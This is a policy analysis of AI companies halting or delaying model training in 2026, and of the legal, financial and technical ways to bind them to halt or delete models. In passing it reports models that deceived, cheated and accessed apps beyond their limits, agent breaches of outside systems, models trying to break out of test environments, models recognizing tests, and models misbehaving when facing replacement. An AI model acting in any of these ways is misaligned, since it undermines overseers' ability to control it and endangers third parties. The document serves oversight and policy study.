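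Cancelling the release had a commercial cost. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) notes that the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Anthropic was attracting customers with a cheaper model nearly as good as its best, and Reece expected the cancellation to disappoint customers thinking of switching back to OpenAI. He also suspected that OpenAI had arranged the newspaper story to lower expectations before the conference.

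When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up an upgrade rather than a product line. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and two more models in the same family the week before the cancellation. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so customers waited two to six weeks longer for a better model than if GPT-6.1 had come out in October. A model that behaves deceptively and ignores limits is also a bad product, so OpenAI may have been protecting itself, much as chemical companies were when they reduced accidents at their own plants.

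Withholding a release also does not reduce the risk inside the company. OpenAI's staff could still run GPT-6.1 Astra, and both breaches in 2026 involved models that were being tested. Jain acknowledged this when she said development had to be safe whether a model stayed inside the company or went to users.

### Leaders call for a slower pace

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two halts, the heads of rival AI laboratories publicly backed slower development. Sceptics dared them to follow through. Anthropic had already gone further in June, when it warned on its blog about models that improve themselves and called for a global pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

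The dare was fair, since a company can state its support without giving anything up. But a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone. In the earlier example, each of the two laboratories gained only if both halted, so their leaders would call for a joint halt and keep working until they got one.

A government could have ended the deadlock by imposing the same pace on everyone, but the American government did not want to. Condon reports that President Trump agreed with China's President Xi Jinping in late September to share information about AI dangers, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Trump argued that people asking for a slowdown wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead of China.

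That autumn, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a three-part plan. Companies would let in embedded evaluators, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek coordination with China. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one part it could carry out alone. It had begun working with some evaluators by November.

### Anthropic's six weeks

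Anthropic then slowed down on its own. In November it delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. It also held models back from general release. It had done the same in the first half of the year with Mythos, its most capable model for hacking, before releasing a safer version in June.

If that is right, the delay differs from OpenAI's two training halts, which both followed a breach. A company that stops after an accident may only be limiting the damage to itself. Anthropic chose a date in advance and delayed its next model while a competitor was releasing new ones. But it also had other reasons to slow down. Amodei was campaigning for laws to slow AI development, and his case would be more persuasive if Anthropic had already slowed its own. He described the company's voluntary steps as a demonstration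 of its belief in the principles behind them.

The delay also seems to have had very little effect on the pace of AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of AI progress to estimate that the six-week delay would set progress back by a median of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of its length. The effect is probably small because delaying one training run leaves most other work untouched. Researchers can keep running experiments and improving existing models, the company can use the computers for something else, and other companies don't stop. The exact number deserves little weight because it depends on assumptions about how fast AI is speeding up its own development, which nobody can measure well. But the estimate would have to be wrong by a large factor for the delay to matter much.

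Alongside the delay, Anthropic adopted an experimental rule to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The rule addresses the danger that each model helps build the next one faster than people can check it, by giving staff time to find problems in a model before it contributes to its successor.

A rough calculation gives an upper limit on how much such a wait could slow this process. Suppose, for illustration, that a company produces a new model every 90 days and that each model depends entirely on help from the previous one.

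| Wait before using a new model | Time from one model to the next | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | |
| 14 days | 104 days | 16% |
| 60 days | 150 days | 67% |
| 90 days | 180 days | 100% |

The real effect would be smaller, because researchers can continue with the older model while they wait. A 14-day wait is therefore mainly useful for checking, and a company that wanted to slow down substantially would need about 60 to 90 days. Any fixed wait has a larger effect if models arrive faster. With a new model every 30 days, a 14-day wait would add up to 47%, and a company would find the rule harder to keep when it mattered most.

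The wait begins when a new model is ready, which staff can easily recognize, and the end date follows from that. This makes the rule clearer than most capability thresholds. However, outsiders cannot tell whether an engineer has used the new model during the wait, though an embedded evaluator could check the usage records. Calling the rule experimental also lets Anthropic drop it without appearing to break a promise.

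### Astra and the Critical threshold

Astra is the only case in which a company formally declared that a model had reached the level at which its own policy provides for a halt. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical for hacking if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

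OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, let the rest continue, and began monitoring everything the model did with tools. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public example of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

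The company then spent 25 days gathering evidence. Astra got a perfect score on a standard test of building attacks from known flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and found two previously unknown flaws. Experts also had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke through the defences of both. OpenAI then rated it Critical.

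This result is encouraging for capability thresholds. Anthropic had found its biological tests too weak to settle whether a model was dangerous, but hacking is easier to test because an attack on a test computer either works or fails. OpenAI also warned before it was certain and took precautions at once.

The rating itself did not stop training or the release. OpenAI's duty to halt development lasts only until it has specified the necessary safeguards. It had published a list of new security controls on 7 August, the same day as its warning, so it could argue that it met this condition almost immediately. The largest training run restarted four days before the rating. Two days after the rating, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release, with stronger protections against harmful hacking.

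OpenAI justified the release by arguing that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another, OpenAI gave models extremely hard tasks and an opportunity to break into the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also initially limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

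These are large improvements, but the first figure still means that about one attempt in twelve got past the model's own refusals, and OpenAI was relying on other filters to catch those. The second figure depends on Astra not recognizing the temptation as a test, and frontier models are increasingly able to recognize tests. The framework left OpenAI to choose whether to release the model on this evidence or wait for more, and a careful company might reasonably have done either.

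The public record fits two explanations for the order of events. OpenAI may have acted earlier than it had to so that the safeguards would be ready when the rating came, which is what a good margin of safety should achieve. But a company that controls the date of the rating can also finish its safeguards before declaring it, so that its duty to halt never takes effect. Astra's abilities probably changed little between the warning and the rating, and OpenAI continued some of its development throughout.

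### Halts that no threshold required

The attack on Hugging Face caused the largest halt in training, which began in late July, more than a week before OpenAI said that Astra might be Critical. The attack was the most damaging breach of the year, and one of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had rated that model High, which is below the level that requires a halt in development.

OpenAI acknowledged in August that it needed a "broader approach" than the framework provided and said it would revise the framework. The framework is based on what a model can do, but the July attack also depended on what the agents were inclined to do and how well OpenAI had contained them. A pledge triggered only by ability would not cover a moderately capable model in a badly secured laboratory.

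No published threshold appears to have required the September halt or the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra either. After the August halt, OpenAI began to demand stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Outsiders don't know how high that bar was, so they can't tell whether a slightly better model would have passed or whether OpenAI would lower the bar next time.

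Anthropic's delay was also voluntary, as far as its policy shows. The threshold that the company declared met that month did not require a delay. Neither of the two situations in the policy's appendix seemed to apply, because OpenAI was close behind and recovering from two breaches.

Nearly all the halts of 2026 were therefore decisions to stop rather than the fulfillment of earlier commitments. OpenAI came closest to keeping a commitment when it restricted Astra in August, because it acted under a framework it had published in advance.

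### How much a short halt can prove

An optimist would say that both companies gave up time and money without anyone forcing them to. OpenAI stopped while Anthropic carried on, and Anthropic later stopped while OpenAI was releasing new models. On this view, the halts show that companies sometimes act even when no law or contract binds them. They also suggest that the companies will do more than their written promises require, since they did so several times.

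The opposite view is that the losses from these halts were too small to show much about what companies would do when a halt meant a large loss. In the earlier calculation, an organization lost 80 by giving up a project, and it took a penalty of 160 to make it stop. If it would lose the same 80 by halting for a year, and the loss builds up evenly, it would lose about 3 in a two-week halt, and a penalty of just over 6 would be enough. For a company about to sell shares, ordinary worry about another scandal could easily match that penalty.

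In a race, a leader that halts would probably lose little in the first few weeks, while its rivals are still behind, but much more once one of them is about to overtake it. None of the halts in 2026 lasted long enough to put a company in that position. OpenAI resumed its largest run after about a month, and its September halt lasted less than two weeks.

A list of halts alone also makes companies look more willing to stop than they are, because they announce halts but seldom disclose that they saw a warning and continued. Harrison Dupré reports that Anthropic and Meta found breaches similar to OpenAI's after the July attack, yet Anthropic was insisting in mid-August that it had no need to slow down. Anthropic's breaches may have been less serious than OpenAI's.

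The record gives good reason to expect companies to pause for days or weeks when something has visibly gone wrong and they know how to fix it, but very little reason to expect them to halt for many months with no known fix and a rival catching up. Even a short halt can end too early. OpenAI judged it safe to resume in August, and its second escape happened within a month.

Anthropic's delay could add to this evidence because it began without an accident and has a stated minimum length. In early December, less than half of that minimum had passed, and the company could still shorten or extend the delay. If the safety work takes longer than six weeks, Anthropic will have to decide in January whether to end the delay on schedule or extend it until the work is done.

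## Legal and technical ways to bind an AI company to halt or to delete a model

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to halt. To make a firmer promise, a company needs an outsider that can enforce it, such as a regulator, a court or a business partner. Three laws and one voluntary accord come closest to binding the leading AI companies this way, but none clearly lets an official stop a training run.

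| Text | Status in December 2026 | Highest penalty | Can officials order a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Apparently not |
| EU AI Act | Fines possible since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Of sales in the EU, but probably not of training |
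| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | None | No |

### State laws that enforce a company's own policy

SB 53 makes a company's safety framework legally binding for as long as the company keeps it in place. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and earned over $500 million in the previous year must publish a framework and comply with it. If the framework promises a pause at some threshold, a company that trains past the threshold breaks the law.

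However, the act does not require a framework to include a pause, and a company can rewrite its framework whenever it likes. It then has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. A company might therefore drop a pause just before it would take effect and explain the change a month later.

The fines are also small. If a halt would cost a company a hypothetical $10 million a day, the fines would take back only a tenth of what it gained by continuing, even if each day of further training counted as a separate violation and the state detected every one.

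Only the state's attorney general can sue for these fines. The act authorizes court orders to protect employees who report dangers, but none to halt a model. The attorney general might use California's general law against unlawful business practices to ask a court to make a company follow its framework, but the company could then amend the framework.

SB 53 is more useful for making a halt believable. It forbids companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how they follow their frameworks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that announced a halt but secretly kept training would probably break this rule. Employees responsible for managing catastrophic risks could report it to the attorney general, and the company could not legally punish them for doing so.

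The act requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but most kinds of incident count only if they involve death, injury or a catastrophe. OpenAI's agents are not known to have injured anyone when they attacked Hugging Face in July, so the attack would probably count only if they had also deceived OpenAI to get round its controls.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and the government checks their claims. The paper calls the law a critical first step but says California still needs better evaluation and fuller reports of serious incidents.

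New York's law is similar. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, lists the law's duties but no power to halt training. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new state office can demand further reports. As in California, a company that fails to follow its own framework can be fined.

Both states considered stronger rules. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025). Legislators had already removed a requirement to hire outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. They later cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's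 *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) notes. The bill, titled the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required a developer, before training a model, to be able to shut it down fully and promptly. According to a California Assembly analysis, operators of large computing clusters would also have needed a way to cut off a customer's training run. A regulator could have relied on a shutdown mechanism that already worked, although having one would not have obliged anyone to use it.

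Even the weaker state laws may not last. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. The president ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In June 2026 two members of Congress, one from each party, published a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

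### Europe's power over sales

The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these laws that allows a fine large enough to hurt a large company. A fine of 3% of worldwide sales would be $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion. Under the Act, the European Commission can also evaluate a general-purpose model and require its developer to reduce serious risks, restrict the model's sale in Europe, or withdraw or recall it.

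But the act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company could therefore argue that the Commission has no authority over an unreleased model in an American data centre. Both of OpenAI's breaches in 2026 happened during its own research and testing. A company could also stop selling in Europe and carry on.

A voluntary code of practice goes further. Companies that signed its safety chapter in 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised to continue developing a model only if they judged its systemic risks acceptable. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, as under the Seoul pledge, but has to explain them to the Commission. Meta never signed the code, and signatories can leave it and show in some other way that they comply with the act.

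### An accord without penalties

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super Intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor would assess the controls, and an independent board committee would make sure any problems were fixed.

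None of these four measures is a promise to halt. The accord adds no legal requirements, although according to its text, laws might eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

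In December the companies added deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they will form the internal teams, hire auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they will have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

These promises are easy to check, because it will be clear on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. But the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish, and a company that misses a deadline pays no penalty. A company could give the accord some legal force in California by writing the accord's measures into its safety framework, though it could later remove them.

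### Proposals to block training or limit intelligence

On 30 November 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately proposed stronger rules. Amodei outlined principles for a federal law. In passages quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that the government should be able to block a company's internal training as well as its releases if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Officials would have to follow a set procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions made in secret. He also wants a 60- to 90-day waiting period before a much more capable model can help improve later ones, and an agency that could extend it.

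Anthropic could not amend such a law the way it amended its own policy. The law would also restrict Anthropic's rivals, which would remove the company's main reason for withdrawing its promise to pause. But the proposal still leaves officials to decide how much risk is unacceptable, so a president who wanted faster progress could appoint people who would never judge the risk unacceptable.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obey the new law. Liability gives a company a reason to stop before an accident, but it works less well for a catastrophe because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

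OpenAI's leaders made a less specific proposal. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI can surpass people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, a tester records the probability p that the model gave to each word that actually came next. For a text of N words,

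perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and better models score lower. Outsiders with access to a model could run this test, so a perplexity limit would be a clearer trigger than most. But further training can make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while its model became more dangerous.

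Constantin notes that the proposal does not give the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh, because OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes itself as a starting point for shared standards. Until somebody supplies the missing parts, the promise is too incomplete for any company to break.

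Neither plan is close to becoming law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in September, with Trump still opposed to regulation. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that Amodei's ideas had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

### Boards and trusts

A company can also try to bind itself through its own charter. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This protects directors who decide to halt, because shareholders would struggle to sue them for giving up profit, but it does not oblige them to halt. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the public purpose, and few of them are likely to want a halt.

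Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent of the shareholders, and its special class of stock was designed to let it eventually elect a majority of the board. Directors it chose could order a halt or refuse to weaken the safety policy. But a large enough majority of the other shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so shareholders who would lose money from a halt could overrule the trust.

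When OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it made promises to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Under these terms, a safety committee of its nonprofit parent can stop a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Promises to public officials are harder to take back, and OpenAI cannot quietly rewrite these, but the committee still decides whether to use its power.

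Directors who use such a power may be forced to reverse their decision. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive, as it was legally entitled to do. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. The board had not been trying to halt a model, but directors who tried to halt one would face employees with the same financial interest in the company's growth.

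### Money at stake

The threat of lawsuits from misled investors makes some of a company's announcements more credible. For example, if a company tells investors that it stopped training on a certain day, its own computer logs could prove whether that was true.

A promise about the future, by contrast, is fraudulent only if the company did not mean it at the time, so a company that sincerely promised to halt and later changed its mind has usually done nothing illegal. Investors can also recover only what they lost, and they would have no loss to claim if the company broke its promise and its shares rose because training continued. Securities law can therefore help outsiders believe that a halt has happened, but it gives a company little reason to halt.

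A deposit would penalize the breach itself. The company could place money with an independent trustee, who would give it to charities if an outside evaluator found that the company had trained past a threshold. The company could not change these terms alone. Dividing the money among many charities would make it hard for the company to buy them all off, as Schelling suggested for the house buyer's bet. No leading AI company is known to have set up such a deposit, and it would have to be very large to deter a breach. If halting would cost $2 billion and a breach had an even chance of being detected, the company would have to deposit at least $4 billion.

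A company that issues a sustainability-linked bond agrees to pay more interest if it misses an environmental target. The Italian energy company Enel missed its 2023 target for greenhouse gas emissions and had to pay an extra quarter of a percentage point on many of its bonds, but this penalty was too small to make it meet the target. An AI company could borrow on similar terms, with a much higher penalty for training past a threshold. Lenders would readily accept these terms because they would receive the extra interest, but for the same reason they would have little interest in preventing the breach.

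### Evaluators and limits on computing power

Most of these arrangements depend on somebody noticing a breach. Embedded evaluators could often notice one within days, because they can read internal messages and see which jobs are running. But Anthropic admits its evaluators voluntarily, so it can send them away. Amodei's proposed law would require every frontier company to admit them and add compulsory tests by government agencies or organizations those agencies license.

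Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, supports those measures but doubts that halts based on safety assessments will work well. He thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak to prevent contested judgement calls about which models to block. He still thinks the government should have the power to block them, because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the risks of their own work. But he would rather limit how much computing power companies may use for AI research.

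Inspectors can enforce such a limit without agreeing on how dangerous a model is, because they only have to count chips and hours. The limit also slows research before anyone has built a dangerous model, whereas a threshold has no effect until a model reaches it. This matters if, as Lifland believes, making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress and probably an agreement with China. He also favours waiting periods, but estimates that periods of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months.

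The main objection is that computing power is a poor measure of danger. In the example in Anthropic's policy, algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, so under a fixed limit a company could do the equivalent of nine times as much research after two years. Regulators would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year to hold research steady. A limit also restricts harmless work as well as dangerous work. If regulators exempt safety research, companies will describe more of their work as safety research, and officials will again have to make judgement calls. Under Amodei's approach, a company can instead earn permission to continue by improving its safeguards.

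A limit on computing power still looks better than a risk assessment as the basis for a promise that has to hold under pressure, because a company will find it harder to dispute a meter reading. The two could also be combined, with a low default limit that a company could raise by convincing a regulator that its safeguards were good enough.

Either rule would require somebody to monitor data centres. A training run on 100,000 advanced chips might draw 150 megawatts, which a power company would notice. But if the site normally uses 1,000 megawatts, and customer demand makes that vary by 200 in either direction, the variation could hide the run. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to detect from outside because much of it consists of running a model, which a company also does to serve its customers.

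To detect secret training, inspectors would need records from the chips. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips store occasional snapshots of the weights they are working on. The company would give inspectors a full record of its training, and the inspectors would rerun random parts to check whether the results matched the snapshots. No government is known to require this yet. Inspectors would also need a list of all the chips, because a company could train secretly on chips it had not declared.

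### Pledges that depend on other people

OpenAI has promised in its charter since 2018 that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter's example of a typical trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI has never announced that a rival met this condition, and it decides for itself which rivals share its values.

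Altman and Brockman wrote in November that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control. They called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". But OpenAI's rivals have not signed a common agreement, so a company that made the commitment could not count on the others to do the same.

A better design would have each company sign the same promise to halt at a stated threshold and leave its signature with a trustee. The trustee would publish the signatures only after every company on the list had signed, so no company would risk being the only one to halt. Inspectors would also have to check that the companies kept the promise.

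American antitrust law is another obstacle because it restricts agreements among competitors to limit output. Companies would want clearance from the Justice Department or an exemption from Congress before signing such an agreement. The signatories of the White House accord have agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and they could negotiate at those meetings, but the accord cannot exempt them from antitrust law.

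Researchers could make their own pledge, modelled on the mirror-life appeal, not to work on models above a stated level of ability until independent experts accepted that the work was safe. The pledge could take effect once, say, half the senior researchers at each leading company had signed. The revolt at OpenAI in 2023 is evidence that employees can force a company to reverse a decision within days if nearly all of them act together.

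But that revolt protected the value of the employees' shares, while a refusal to train models would reduce it. Constantin mentions that 1,134 employees of OpenAI and other companies signed an earlier call in July 2026, but signing is much easier than refusing to work. Employees may also lose this power as AI does more of the research.

### What survives when a company deletes a model

Destroying a model is in some ways harder than dismantling a bomb. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive, and every copy works as well as the original. A company keeps backups and runs a popular model on many machines, some of which may belong to cloud providers. Inspectors in South Africa could add up the uranium, but there is no fixed total for files because copying one leaves the original unchanged. Deleting the company's copies also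 leaves any stolen copy intact.

The company also still has its training data, code and experienced staff. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $110 million in two years, even if chips get no cheaper. In the earlier example, the organization had no reason to rebuild because rebuilding cost 90 and it stood to gain only 80. At this rate, the cost would fall below 80 in about six weeks. Newer models may also keep some of the deleted model's abilities if the company trained them on that model's answers. An order to destroy a dangerous model should therefore cover earlier saved versions, any models derived from it and perhaps the code.

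Inspectors can confirm that a particular machine no longer holds the weights by filling all of its memory with random data and then having the machine send the data back. If it returns everything correctly, there was no room left for the old files. If a company has only ever stored the weights in encrypted form, a faster method is to destroy the key, which makes every stored copy useless. Inspectors would have to supervise the key from the start, since any unencrypted copy would still be usable.

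Before the deletion, inspectors should also calculate a digital fingerprint of the weights and test the model. They could later show that the company had destroyed the right file and how dangerous the model was. This would avoid Iraq's mistake of destroying the evidence along with the weapons. But no test can rule out a copy on a drive the inspectors have never seen.

The US Federal Trade Commission has ordered several companies to delete models because of how the companies obtained their data, not because the models were dangerous. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users, to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. In 2021 it gave Everalbum, a photo storage company, 90 days to delete face recognition models trained on customers' pictures. It gave similar orders to the diet company WW in 2022, over children's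 data, and to the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023.

Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. Lying would have been a crime, and breaking an FTC order can cost a company more than $50,000 a day for each violation. These penalties may be enough to deter a small company with a replaceable model, but they would not deter one whose model earned billions of dollars. A sworn statement is also unreliable if the signer doesn't know where all the copies are.

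The FTC might also have a case against a company that publicly promised to delete a dangerous model and then kept it, since the agency can act against businesses that deceive their customers. But it has recently become more lenient towards AI companies. In December 2025 it cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, after the Trump administration told it to review orders that burdened AI innovation.

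In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases, and of those it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons were that some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, some users valued older models, researchers could still learn from them, and the models might have interests of their own.

Anthropic's promise to keep model weights would still let it delete a model that proved too dangerous during training, unless staff had already used it heavily. But if a released model later turned out to be dangerous, Anthropic would have to either break the promise or protect the weights from theft for as long as it stayed in business.
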